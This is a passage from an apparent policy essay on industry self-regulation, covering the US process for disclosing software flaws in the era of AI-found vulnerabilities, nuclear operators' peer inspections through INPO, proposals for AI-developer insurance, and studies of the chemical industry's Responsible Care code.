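The attackers had the NSA's own work, so they did not need to rediscover the flaw. The rediscovery rate does not include this risk of theft. In the example above, adding a 5 per cent yearly chance of theft (an invented figure) to RAND's 5.7 per cent would raise the five-year risk from 25 to 42 per cent. That is just over the break-even point, so the board should now disclose. A theft may also expose many flaws at once, whereas rediscovery usually exposes one at a time. A board that considers each flaw separately can easily overlook the growing risk of holding a large collection.

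The White House published the revised charter six months after the attack. The Washington Times (2017) linked its release to concern about lost hacking tools, and Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017) described it as a response to calls for openness that had grown after the leak. Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator, had spent the previous months reviewing the process, according to Henderson's *Post-WannaCry, White House Clarifies Approach to Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017).

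### Objections and replies

The process is executive policy. Congress has written only the reporting requirements into law, so a president can change the rest, although the administration must notify the congressional intelligence committees. Healey told Zero Day in early 2025 that he could easily imagine the Trump administration reversing the default, so that agencies would keep flaws secret unless they had a reason to disclose them. In 2017, members of both parties introduced the PATCH Act, which would have given the board a basis in law, but it did not pass.

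Magill observed that courts will sometimes hold an agency to a rule it adopted voluntarily. But a software company can hardly sue over a flaw that nobody has told it about. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) described the process as an internal executive-branch framework in which the answer to whether to disclose a flaw is "it depends".

Joyce defended deciding case by case, arguing that the government needs some secret flaws to pursue "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked" (quoted in the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight*, 2017), and that weighing the risks is one of its vital responsibilities. This is a good argument against a duty to disclose every flaw, but it does not explain why the procedure for weighing the risks should be left out of law, since a law could require a board and a vote without dictating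 the result.

Critics also object that the agencies that use the flaws help decide whether to keep them secret. No member of the review board represents software makers or the public. A company deciding whether to keep a dangerous product has the same conflict of interest, but outsiders usually know that the product exists. In a contested vote, the NSA may know much more about the flaw than the Commerce Department does, and Commerce cannot ask an outside expert without revealing the secret.

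In defence of the process, the government can cite the civilian departments on the board and the NSA's second job of protecting American systems. In January 2020 the NSA won praise for telling Microsoft about a severe flaw in Windows, though OODA Loop's *Flaws in the U.S. Vulnerabilities Equities Process* doubted that this proved a change of culture. The NSA has its own reason to disclose flaws that threaten American networks as much as foreign ones. A flaw that is very useful abroad but only moderately dangerous at home is a harder test, and the public never learns how the board votes on such flaws.

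Outsiders also have difficulty checking whether agencies follow the rules. Agencies broke the rules from 2010 to 2013, and the public found out only afterwards. The charter sets no penalty for an agency that fails to submit a flaw. In the two-laboratory game, therefore, both *q* and *F* are close to zero as far as outsiders can see.

Officials reply that the intelligence committees receive a classified report every year. It lists how many flaws the agencies submitted, excluded from review and disclosed. Wyden sits on the Senate committee, and his office told Zero Day that this is not enough. An aide said the public does not know how often offensive agencies outvote defensive ones, or how many decisions follow an appeal. An enemy would learn very little about any particular flaw from such totals if they were published a year late. The committees also depend on what the agencies choose to report,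 because nobody outside the executive branch regularly compares the submissions with what the agencies hold.

Some outside experts have nevertheless defended the arrangement. *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, written after the Shadow Brokers leak but before WannaCry, calls it a good process for a critical function and urges the White House and the NSA to act openly to keep the public's trust. Few states have published a comparable process.

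### When AI finds the flaws

The board's procedures date from a time when finding a serious flaw took a skilled person weeks or months. In 2026 AI systems began finding them in large numbers. An early version of Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic offers only to approved organisations, reportedly helped to identify 271 flaws in the Firefox browser, according to WiredGov's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence* (2026). That is about seven times as many as the US government disclosed in fiscal 2023. In October, AI found serious flaws in PHP, software that runs millions of websites. The flaws had gone unnoticed for decades, and some governments and companies took their sites offline to fix them, according to a letter from senators released by the Senate Commerce Committee (2026).

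Attackers also use AI to find flaws. In May the Atlantic Council described Google's report of the first known case in which hackers used AI to find and exploit a zero-day. By September the Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) had reported that AI was measurably changing how fast people discover and exploit flaws.

The estimates from 2017 are therefore probably too low now, at least for flaws that current models can find. If the yearly rate rose to 50 per cent (again an invented figure), the chance that someone else would find a given flaw within five years would be about 97 per cent. Different laboratories may also use similar models to search the same code and find the same flaws within weeks of each other. China has such tools as well as the United States, according to an article featured in Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability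 Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026). These points all favour disclosing flaws over keeping them secret.

A shortage of flaws could instead make agencies more reluctant to disclose them. *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports the cryptographer Matthew Green's argument that software makers may use AI to find and repair flaws before anyone can exploit them, which would leave governments with fewer to use. An agency with few working flaws left would value each one more and might fight harder to keep it secret. A flaw that survived repeated AI searches might also be unlikely to be rediscovered until a better model came out.

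For now, repairs lag behind reports. Moussouris wrote in Luta Security's *Gold Eagle* that makers had repaired only 97 of the nearly 1,600 valid flaws Anthropic had reported to them (about 6 per cent). The board's reasoning depends on makers repairing the flaws it discloses and users installing the repairs. If a volunteer who maintains a free program already has hundreds of reports waiting, one more from the NSA may do little good for months. That makes it more important to know how many disclosed flaws get repaired, a number ODNI does not collect.

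The government's main response has been Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for flaws found with AI. President Trump ordered it in June 2026, and it opened in July under the Treasury. It is meant to sort reports, remove duplicates and help makers repair the worst flaws first. Participation is voluntary. Experts quoted in Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought it could help publicize repairs but doubted it had the staff or trust to handle many reports. Moussouris warned that a central store of unrepaired flaws would attract hackers. The Shadow Brokers leak is a good reason to take her warning seriously, even though Gold Eagle collects flaws in order to fix them.

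The same order gives the NSA a role in classified tests of AI models' ability to find and exploit software flaws, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026). The NSA may therefore be among the first to learn what a new model can find, and it perhaps has more use for unknown flaws than any other agency.

Healey and Daniel argued in September that the coming surge in flaws requires changes to the equities process itself. Congress has taken a smaller step. In May the Senate Intelligence Committee voted 14 to 3 to approve a bill that includes a study of the process, according to its *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. The House intelligence committee had passed its own version of the annual bill by July, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026).

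The Senate text of a bill before the U.S. Congress would give the NSA's director 90 days to evaluate whether the process can handle weaknesses in AI systems, such as ways to steal a model or get round its safety controls. The director would also have to report whether reviewing these weaknesses would send companies more notices than they could handle. The evaluation would cover flaws in AI, but most of the surge in discovered flaws consists of those that AI finds in ordinary software. The bill would leave the first assessment to the NSA, which runs the board's secretariat and uses the flaws that the board decides to keep secret.

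## Nuclear power: operators who inspect each other

American nuclear power companies accept much closer checking than the agencies that keep software flaws secret do. Since the early 1980s, they have sent staff to inspect one another's plants through an institute they own and fund.

US nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations because of an accident. On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape from a reactor. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. Eighteen months earlier, a similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had made much the same mistake. Their reactor was running at low power and suffered no serious damage, but nobody made sure that the operators in Pennsylvania heard about it.

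President Carter's commission on the accident called for stricter federal rules and told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". Two months later, in December 1979, the companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). An industry committee had also recommended such an institute, according to an early account in a National Academies volume.

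### Why one company's accident was everyone's problem

The accident at Three Mile Island stopped the growth of American nuclear power, including for companies that had done nothing wrong. "The industry knows we sink or swim together," said Michael Morris, chairman of the utility American Electric Power, in Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry*.

The Price-Anderson Act also gives the companies a financial stake in each other's safety. It limits what a reactor's owner must pay the public after an accident, and since 1975 it has made the owners of all commercial reactors share the cost when the damage exceeds the insurance on the reactor that failed.

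Suppose an accident causes $5 billion of damage and the owners of 100 reactors split the bill equally, at $50 million per reactor (the figures are invented). A company with one reactor could spend $20 million on a measure that lowers the chance of such an accident by one percentage point. This would save the group $50 million on average, but the company's share of the saving would be only $500,000, so it would not pay for the measure if it thought only about the shared bill. The other owners would together be $49.5 million better off on average if they could make it pay. A real owner would also lose its reactor, so it has more reason to be careful than the example suggests, but the shared bill still gives every company a financial interest in the safety of plants it does not own.

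Utilities had that interest before 1979 but created nothing like INPO. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the best-known academic study of the institute, Joseph Rees found that people in the industry remembered each utility of that time as an "island unto itself". Devanney, who blogs about nuclear power, argues that the companies understood only after Three Mile Island that they were insuring each other.

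### Inspectors on loan

The presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies. It described the institute's methods in *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of its 2011 report. At the time, 26 companies ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected each site every two years.

An inspection team had about 20 members. A third were permanent INPO staff, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks studying data from the plant, two weeks at the site, and another week or two writing and reviewing its report. Its members watched operators handle simulated emergencies and examined maintenance, training and how staff dealt with problems they had found themselves. INPO avoided checklists because it did not want plants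 to concentrate on ticking boxes.

This arrangement largely solves the problem of overseers knowing less than the firms they oversee. INPO matches the industry's salaries, which government agencies often cannot do, and borrowed inspectors take good ideas back to their employers. But these inspectors also return to work for the companies they have been judging, and the chief executives of those companies hold most of the seats on INPO's board. In a government regulator, these ties would seem likely to lead to regulatory capture.

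INPO gives each site a grade from 1 (best) to 5 and sends the assessment only to the company's chief executive and the site's managers. At an annual conference, however, INPO's president meets privately with the chief executives and tells them the grade of every site. An executive whose plant has a 4 must explain why at the meeting. At the dinner for all attendees, INPO names only the plants that earned a 1. Around 2010, about 40 per cent of sites had a 1, 40 to 50 per cent had a 2, and 10 to 15 per cent had a 3 or 4. No site had received a 5 since the late 1980s.

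These meetings make chief executives pay attention to individual reactors. Morris told Claims Journal that he always knew what was happening at his company's two reactors but was less sure about two of its coal-fired units. An executive might dismiss a civil servant's complaint as ignorant of the business, but the others at the meeting run the same kind of plant and might have to help pay for an accident at his.

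### What a bad grade costs

INPO cannot fine a company or close a reactor. Part of the penalty comes from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by its policyholders. NEIL covers the companies' own losses, such as damage to a plant and interruptions to its power output, while the Price-Anderson pool pays for harm to the public.

NEIL is allowed to see INPO's grades, and it charges less to insure sites with good ones. It also requires policyholders to be active members of INPO or to show that they have equivalent oversight. According to *Changing Business as Usual*, no company had ever tried to show equivalent oversight, and NEIL's board would quickly discuss cancelling the insurance of a company that left INPO. Membership is legally voluntary, but a company that resigned would risk losing the insurance on one of its most valuable assets.

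The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, can order a plant to shut down. It keeps inspectors at every site and publishes inspection findings. INPO meets with the agency four times a year to discuss trends and notifies it of serious problems at particular plants.

The NRC has come close to delegating its authority over operator training. Federal rules require companies to train their operators properly, and the NRC relies on an accrediting board that works through INPO to judge the training programmes. In an interview with Gallier (2026), *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*, INPO executive Jeff Place said that five members decide each case and that three of them must come from outside the nuclear utilities. The NRC checks the process every year.

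Electric utilities regulated themselves far less successfully without such a regulator. They opposed federal rules on toxic ash from coal-fired power stations and offered a voluntary plan, and the Environmental Protection Agency held back from regulating. In 2008 an earthen dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash. The dam belonged to the Tennessee Valley Authority, which also ran nuclear plants under INPO's supervision. Its record with coal ash suggests that belonging to a cautious industry body does not make a company cautious in all its work.

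### Peach Bottom

The oil spill commission wrote that a grade of 5 triggers a shutdown. That grade did not trigger one in 1986 at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant that the Philadelphia Electric Company ran for itself and several co-owners.

| Date | INPO | NRC |
|---|---|---|
| December 1984 | Finds declining performance and warns the chief executive | |
| December 1985 | Inspects again and gives a 5 | |
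| June 1986 | | Issues a $200,000 penalty for operators' errors |
| October 1986 | Raises the grade to 4 | |
| November 1986 | | Chairman meets the chief executive privately |
| March 1987 | | Orders the plant to shut down |
| September 1987 | Lowers the grade to 5 again | Rejects the company's explanation |
| January 1988 | Writes to a committee of the company's board | |

In late 1986 the company hired six General Electric engineers to work alongside the operators and make them more professional. The operators resented the newcomers. The engineers complained to the company's managers without result, then told the NRC how the operators were behaving. The NRC closed the plant on 31 March 1987 after reports that operators had been sleeping on duty. In later interviews, people who had worked there described video games and rubber-band fights in the control room, and one occasion when everybody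 in the room was asleep.

*Changing Business as Usual* credits INPO's concerns with prompting the shutdown, but INPO's president, Zack Pate, credited the engineers. INPO had warned of low standards and weak supervision for more than two years. Its inspectors apparently had not discovered that operators were sleeping, which was unlikely to happen in front of a visiting team.

INPO put more pressure on the company after the shutdown. At the chief executive's request, it assembled five people from the industry to advise on the plant's recovery, but the company sent a recovery plan to the NRC without properly consulting them. In August, Pate told a committee of the company's board that head office had not changed its approach and that any improvements were unlikely to last. In October, the chief executive asked INPO's team, in effect, why it was still bringing him problems when he had just reorganised.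 In December, the company refused to let INPO read its internal investigation, and agreed only after Pate argued at length with the chief operating officer by phone.

On 11 January 1988 Pate sent the committee's chairman a 12-page letter. He called the operators' conduct an embarrassment to the industry and the nation. He pointed out that the company had removed operators and plant managers, but nobody at head office appeared to have been held accountable for the failure. He asked the company to give copies to NEIL, the co-owners and senior NRC officials, including the chairman. A senior executive at the company forwarded the letter to the NRC with a note that it raised "no new substantive issues" (Austin, 1988). Several top executives eventually lost their jobs.

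As long as INPO sent its warnings only to the chief executive and his colleagues, they could put off acting on them. Pate's letter went to the board, which could dismiss the executives; to the insurer, which could raise its price or withdraw; and to the NRC, which could refuse to let the plant restart. But by then the plant had been closed for nine months and was earning the company nothing. INPO's pressure probably helped to remove the managers, but there is no good reason to think it would have done so without the NRC's order.

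### Did INPO make reactors safer?

American reactors run much better than they did when INPO began. They operated about 60 per cent of the time a year after Three Mile Island and more than 90 per cent by the late 2000s. The oil spill commission also reported that automatic emergency shutdowns had fallen significantly since the 1980s. Each of these shutdowns is a sign that equipment or people have failed, and the sudden change in the plant can cause further failures.

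Rees concluded that INPO had done much to improve safety, mainly through peer pressure, and that this pressure worked partly because the NRC backed it. Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that a 1998 MIT study modelled INPO's effects and found that its work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power.

It is difficult to say how much of the improvement INPO caused. Every nuclear utility joined, so there were no similar American plants outside it for comparison. After the same accident, the NRC tightened its rules on training, control rooms and emergency planning. Operators were also gaining experience with plants that had been new in the 1970s. From the late 1990s, many states opened electricity markets to competition, and companies that specialised in nuclear power bought plants from local utilities. The new owners could earn more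 from every extra hour a reactor ran and could move good managers between plants.

The timing rules out new owners as an explanation for improvements in the 1980s, but INPO and the stricter federal rules arrived together, so their effects are much harder to separate. Companies also had a commercial reason to avoid shutdowns. Place told Camacho that recovering from even a simple one costs roughly $10 million. The Peach Bottom record is better evidence of INPO's influence than the national averages, because it shows what INPO's inspectors found and how the company responded.

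Running time is also an imperfect measure of safety, because a company can keep a reactor running by putting off a needed inspection.

### The hole at Davis-Besse

In March 2002 workers found a cavity in the steel lid of the reactor at Davis-Besse, the plant where the valve had stuck in 1977. Water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten away about six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick held back the high-pressure coolant. The NRC had wanted plants with this type of reactor to check for cracks by the end of 2001, but let Davis-Besse keep running until February. The plant then stayed closed for two years.

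INPO and the NRC both inspected the plant during the years in which the corrosion developed. If two inspectors each have an independent 50 per cent chance of catching a fault, only one fault in four will escape them both. But INPO's and the NRC's inspectors may share the same assumptions about where trouble is likely, in which case a second inspection adds less than this calculation suggests. Borrowing inspectors from other plants could make the problem worse, since people who have grown used to a small leak at their own plant may not be alarmed by one elsewhere.

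INPO does not publish its evaluations, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether its inspectors missed the warning signs or reported them to managers who did nothing. INPO needed better inspections if the inspectors missed the signs, or a stronger penalty if the managers ignored them.

### Private grades

INPO's supporters defend its secrecy because it encourages candour. A manager who expects to see his mistakes in a newspaper or a lawsuit will tell an inspector as little as he can. In private he may admit them, and INPO can then send the lesson to every other site without naming his plant. Before 1979, nobody effectively passed on the lesson of the stuck valve at Davis-Besse to other plants.

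However, people who live near a badly run plant have an interest in knowing about it. If 10 to 15 per cent of 66 sites had a rating of 3 or 4, the neighbours of seven to ten sites did not know that INPO considered their plant among the worst. Secrecy also makes INPO harder to judge. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has sometimes accused both INPO and the NRC of not inspecting plants rigorously enough, and has asked whether a body funded by the industry can be impartial.

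The Peach Bottom case partly supports each side. INPO got inside the plant and found serious problems, which might have been harder if every visit had been reported in the news. But Philadelphia Electric's executives were defensive even in private and kept important evidence from INPO until it insisted. The public can read Pate's letter only because a copy reached the NRC, which later released it.

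The need for candour is a much stronger reason to keep confidential what an operator tells an inspector than to keep the final grade confidential. INPO could keep its detailed reports confidential and still send every failing grade automatically to the company's board, the insurer and the NRC. In 1988 Pate had to ask the company to pass on his letter. By 2011 INPO was itself notifying the NRC of serious problems, which was closer to such a rule, but INPO still decided which problems were serious.

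### Fewer federal inspections

The NRC has recently begun to reduce its own inspections. Congress asked it in 2024 to improve its oversight, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered it to reduce unnecessary burdens on the industry. On 25 March 2026 the agency approved further changes. Together with changes from 2025 and security changes then still proposed, these cut routine inspection hours by 38 per cent, according to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). The agency cited the fleet's improved performance and said some inspections took many hours and found very little.

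The cut to engineering inspections is much deeper. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) reports that the inspections had averaged 280 hours a year. NRC staff proposed a 175-hour inspection every year, but the commissioners chose one every three years, which averages about 58 hours a year, roughly a fifth of the old figure.

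Matthew Marzano, one of the five commissioners, supported most of the changes but wanted to keep the engineering inspections annual. He argued that their purpose is to find equipment nearing failure, so they can be worth doing even if they rarely uncover a serious fault. He added that the changes together would make the NRC rely more on companies to find their own problems, so it should review its agreement with INPO (Marzano, 2026, *Commissioner Marzano's Vote on SECY-26-0014*). The commissioners accepted the proposal for a review, and *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026) directed the staff to carry it out after an assessment due in December 2028.

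INPO's formal role has therefore not changed, and Place told Gallier in January 2026 that INPO's collaboration with the NRC had not changed either. But INPO now does a larger share of the checking because the NRC does less. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, has justified the reductions partly by citing the industry's strong safety culture. He told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

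That may be true, but it is a risky reason for cutting federal inspections. At Peach Bottom, INPO found many of the problems, but the company did not fix them until the NRC closed the plant. The NRC can still close plants, will keep at least two resident inspectors at every site, and can restore inspections if performance declines significantly. But with fewer inspections, the NRC may take longer to notice a decline. It will also publish fewer minor findings, so the public will know less about plants whose INPO grades are already secret.

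The Department of Energy chose nine new reactor companies for a pilot programme to start advanced reactors quickly. By April 2026 only one of them, Natura Resources, had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Another, Oklo, hoped to join that year. An adviser to a third, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit because the company did not yet know how the NRC would oversee very small reactors.

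Some of the newer companies' caution about joining INPO is reasonable, because INPO developed its methods at large conventional plants and most of these companies have never built a reactor. They may also need INPO more once they operate plants and look for insurance. Until then, they could free-ride on the older companies' safety record. An accident at one of their reactors would hurt INPO's members too, but the members have little power over a company that has not joined.

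### An INPO for oil

The explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010 killed 11 workers and caused a huge oil spill. The presidential commission on the spill urged the oil industry to create a safety institute modelled on INPO, in addition to stronger federal regulation. It thought oil companies already had the essential incentive, since one company's blowout had damaged the whole industry. It also noted that the federal government controls the offshore oil and could require companies to join the institute before drilling for it.

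The commission saw several obstacles. A nuclear plant stays in one place and uses one of a few known designs, while exploration rigs move and face different geology each year. Inspectors on loan from a rival oil company might learn valuable secrets, and executives worried that safety agreements might break competition law. The oil industry was also more varied than nuclear power, with small independent drillers alongside global companies, but the commission pointed out that the nuclear industry had been fragmented too before its own accident.

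It insisted that the new institute be separate from the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's main lobbying group, which had a record of opposing stricter safety rules. The Oil & Gas Journal, an industry publication, wrote that the idea deserved serious attention, and observed that BP, which was in charge of the well, had also considered itself committed to the highest standards before the accident.

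In 2011 the offshore oil industry created the Center for Offshore Safety within the American Petroleum Institute (API), which also lobbies for the industry. The centre collects safety data, shares lessons and accredits the firms that audit offshore companies. The government later required operators to have accredited firms audit their safety systems, but did not require them to join the centre. The centre took on some of INPO's functions, but it was less independent of lobbyists, and no mutual insurer required operators to join.

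The lack of an insurer probably matters as much as the link with API. Peer pressure works on executives who want their peers' approval, but a company that does not care about that approval can ignore it unless it has something else to lose. The chemical industry had relied mainly on peer pressure since the 1980s, and the next case examines the results.

### Would AI companies meet the conditions?

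Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks whether an insurer could restrain the companies that develop the most capable AI models. Insurance can make a company careless because someone else will pay for an accident, a problem economists call moral hazard. But an insurer that expects to pay may inspect the company, charge it more for taking risks, or refuse to cover it. Insurance reduces harm only when these measures lower the risk by more than moral hazard raises it.

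Trout sees a large opportunity for insurers in AI because many other incentives to be careful are weak. A developer could cause more damage than it can pay for. Developers are racing for market share, and when one spends heavily on safety research, its rivals get some of the benefit. Many are young companies whose founders may be overconfident. Three Mile Island hurt the reputation of all the nuclear utilities, and a comparable AI accident could do the same to AI developers.

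Trout does not expect these companies to set up a suitable insurer by themselves, and proposes a law that would require cover for catastrophes and encourage a single specialised insurer, preferably a mutual, to provide it. The law would also bar a developer from using an insurer that it owns and that covers nobody else, because such an insurer would have little reason to be strict. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, which may have a commercial interest in the subject, although it did not fund the research.

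Trout also considers the objection that nobody knows how to price such a risk. NEIL can adjust its prices using INPO's grades, which come from inspectors who have spent weeks studying each plant. An AI mutual would need a comparable source of information, and the insured companies would have to let its inspectors in.

In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Simpson, Ortega and Trager are more hopeful about voluntary efforts. They draw four lessons from aviation and four from nuclear power, and argue that industry groups can use companies' expertise to reduce risks without overburdening the companies. They make five recommendations to such groups, including the Frontier Model Forum (an association of AI developers), and two to national regulators.

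INPO's history supports the case for peer inspectors on expertise, since its borrowed inspectors knew the plants better than most outsiders could. But most of the utilities that founded INPO sold electricity in separate territories, so an engineer who learned another plant's methods didn't threaten its business. AI developers sell similar products to many of the same customers, and a rival's engineer who spent two weeks inside one of them might see its unreleased models. Independent inspectors would reduce that risk, but they would lack some of the authority of a peer who runs the same kind of system, so their influence would depend more on the consequences for a company that ignored them.

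AI developers have no equivalent of the Price-Anderson pool, which makes nuclear operators pay for each other's accidents, and no American agency has powers over them like those the NRC used at Peach Bottom. The proposed AI standards body would need substitutes for both. A shared reputation may not be enough, because a developer could also expect to win customers from a rival that had an accident.

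## Chemicals: an industry code without outside checks

In December 1984, toxic gas escaped from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. American chemical companies with no connection to the plant lost public trust as a result, much as nuclear utilities had after Three Mile Island. Their trade association responded with a code of conduct called Responsible Care, but for roughly its first 15 years the code had no visiting inspectors like INPO's and no backing from an insurer.

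Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent, and the unfavourable share rose from 40 to 58 per cent, according to the association's figures cited in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000). Industry polls found that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another. A company that spent heavily on safety could therefore expect little credit for it beyond its neighbourhood.

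Canadian chemical makers introduced Responsible Care in the mid-1980s. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, which later became the American Chemistry Council, adopted it in October 1989 and required every member to accept it. By 2000 the chemical industries of 45 countries had versions of the programme, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop.

A trade association that imposes such a code risks losing members, because companies can enjoy many of the benefits of its lobbying without belonging to it. Jennifer Nash observed in a National Academies volume that associations have imposed such codes only in industries that the public considers unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control.

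### What members promised

Responsible Care had ten guiding principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. The codes covered emergency planning and relations with neighbours, pollution, the safety of chemical processes, workers' health, transport, and what customers did with the products.

The codes required companies to organise certain activities but set no standards for the results. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by redesigning its production or by using less paper in its offices. Each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress once a year. Its chief executive signed the assessment and sent it to the association, which kept it confidential.

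No outsider had to verify these reports. The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the code, but it had never expelled one for this when King and Lenox wrote. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Enforcement was weak partly because competition law often restricts the penalties that rival companies can impose on each other. The association relied on frequent meetings, where strong performers could embarrass or advise weak ones, and it had begun to contact members whose progress looked slow.

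*Policing Pollution* (Gunningham 1994), a report for an Australian government research council, called the programme far-reaching and sophisticated but warned of collective action problems such as free riding.

### Who joins a code that nobody enforces

An unenforced code can attract the worst performers, a problem economists call adverse selection. If outsiders cannot tell good members from bad ones, a poor performer can join and share the reputation of the rest. *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses this problem alongside free riding and moral hazard, which here means joining and then making less effort than promised.

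Suppose membership of a respected code is worth 4 to any chemical company (the figures are invented). Following the code properly costs a clean company 1 and a dirty company 6, while filling in the forms and changing nothing costs either of them 0.5. If members had to comply, the clean company would gain 3 by joining, and the dirty one would lose 2 and so stay out. If nobody checks, both can join, fill in the forms and gain 3.5.

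As in the example of the two laboratories, we can add a chance *q* of exposure and a penalty *F*. The clean company will comply once the average penalty *qF* exceeds 0.5, but it must exceed 3.5 to keep the dirty company out. With a one-in-four chance of exposure, *F* has to exceed 2 for the clean company and 14 for the dirty one. A mild penalty may therefore make cleaner companies comply without keeping out the dirtiest.

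King and Lenox compared members with non-members among about 1,500 American chemical companies, 130 of which belonged in 1990. Members tended to be larger, more concentrated on chemicals and better known, as measured by whether business students recognised their names. They also worked in more polluting branches of the industry, and their plants emitted more than plants of similar size in the same branch.

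This pattern fits adverse selection but does not prove it. Many of the 1990 members had joined the association before it had a code, for lobbying and other services. Companies that joined between 1991 and 1996 were dirtier than those that stayed out, which is better evidence, but so were the companies that left. King and Lenox found no sign that dirty companies were rushing to join or that clean ones were leaving.

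### Did members clean up faster?

Whatever its cause, the difference makes the programme hard to evaluate. If members polluted more before they joined, anyone who simply compares them with non-members will wrongly attribute the extra pollution to the code. The same comparison can overstate the code's benefits if the companies that join were about to clean up anyway.

King and Lenox used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database to which factories have had to report their emissions of listed chemicals since 1987. They followed 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. Because some chemicals are much more harmful than others, King and Lenox gave more weight to those that companies must report to the authorities even when the spill is small. A pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with the amount they would expect given its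 size and branch of the industry.

To account for differences between members and non-members, the researchers adjusted for each company's size, fame, branch and starting level of emissions. After these adjustments, members improved more slowly than non-members, and the difference was statistically significant. The researchers then ran a stricter test that allowed for any permanent trait of a company, measured or not, in effect by comparing its progress before and after it joined or left. Members still improved more slowly, but the difference was no longer significant. Few companies joined or left in those years, so the stricter test had little data to draw on. The researchers were cautious about saying that the programme did harm, but they were more confident that it had not made members improve faster than other companies.

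From 1990, non-members' yearly rate of reduction was about 11 percentage points higher than in 1987–1989, before the programme began, while members' was only about 2 points higher. The industry's total emissions, weighted for toxicity, fell by nearly half over the decade, but the members' code does not seem to explain the fall.

In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an early version of a later study, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found weaknesses in this work. King and Lenox had estimated the size of plants in earlier years from annual changes in production, which factories reported carelessly. A plant whose output fell by 20 per cent might enter 0.8, 8 or 80.

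To deal with the selection problem, the researchers looked for something that makes a company more likely to join but does not otherwise affect the plant under study. Economists call this an instrumental variable. For example, if Dow Chemical faces local pressure over a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care may become more attractive to the whole company. If Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too, for reasons unrelated to conditions in Louisiana. By studying this kind of membership, the researchers could separate the effect of the code from the effect of the type of company that signs it. They also used a company's membership of the association before the code existed as an instrument.

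In the simple comparison, members' plants emitted about 20 per cent more toxic air pollution per employee. With the correction, the gap shrank to between 3 and 5 per cent, too small to distinguish from zero. Most of the original gap was apparently due to the kind of company that joined.

The two researchers' final results, published in 2013 and covering 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, gave a much worse estimate for the programme. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with an equivalent plant outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so this amounts to roughly four years of lost progress.

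An estimate that changes this much between versions is sensitive to how the researchers set up the comparison, so 16 per cent is not a precise measure of harm. The method also assumes that Dow does not take a cleaner process from New Jersey and install it in Louisiana. A transfer like that would make membership look more effective than it was, so it would not explain why the study found no benefit. Neither King and Lenox's paper nor either version of the later study found that membership reduced pollution on average, despite their different methods.

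Joining a code against pollution could make a company pollute more, most likely because membership relieved the pressure on it. King and Lenox compare the code to insurance, because a member accused of damaging the environment could say that it followed accepted industry practice. They also call it a smoke screen, because without a common code, companies would respond to public pressure in different ways, and outsiders could learn from the differences.

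### A better result for accidents

The same two researchers reached a much more favourable conclusion about safety in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), which covers 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001. They counted accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital, which employers must report to the federal workplace safety agency.

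They needed a different instrumental variable here, and chose the share of a company's emissions that consisted of hazardous air pollutants. Federal law already required companies to cut these pollutants, so a company that emitted a lot of them gave up less by promising to reduce pollution and had more reason to join for the publicity. The researchers argued that this share should not affect accidents directly. Equipment that burns or absorbs fumes before they leave a chimney does not prevent workers from falling or tanks from bursting.

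Their presentation *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* gives the actual accident rates and the model's estimates of what membership changed:

| Accidents per 100 plants a year | All | Related to process safety or the codes | Fatal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-members, actual | 1.12 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
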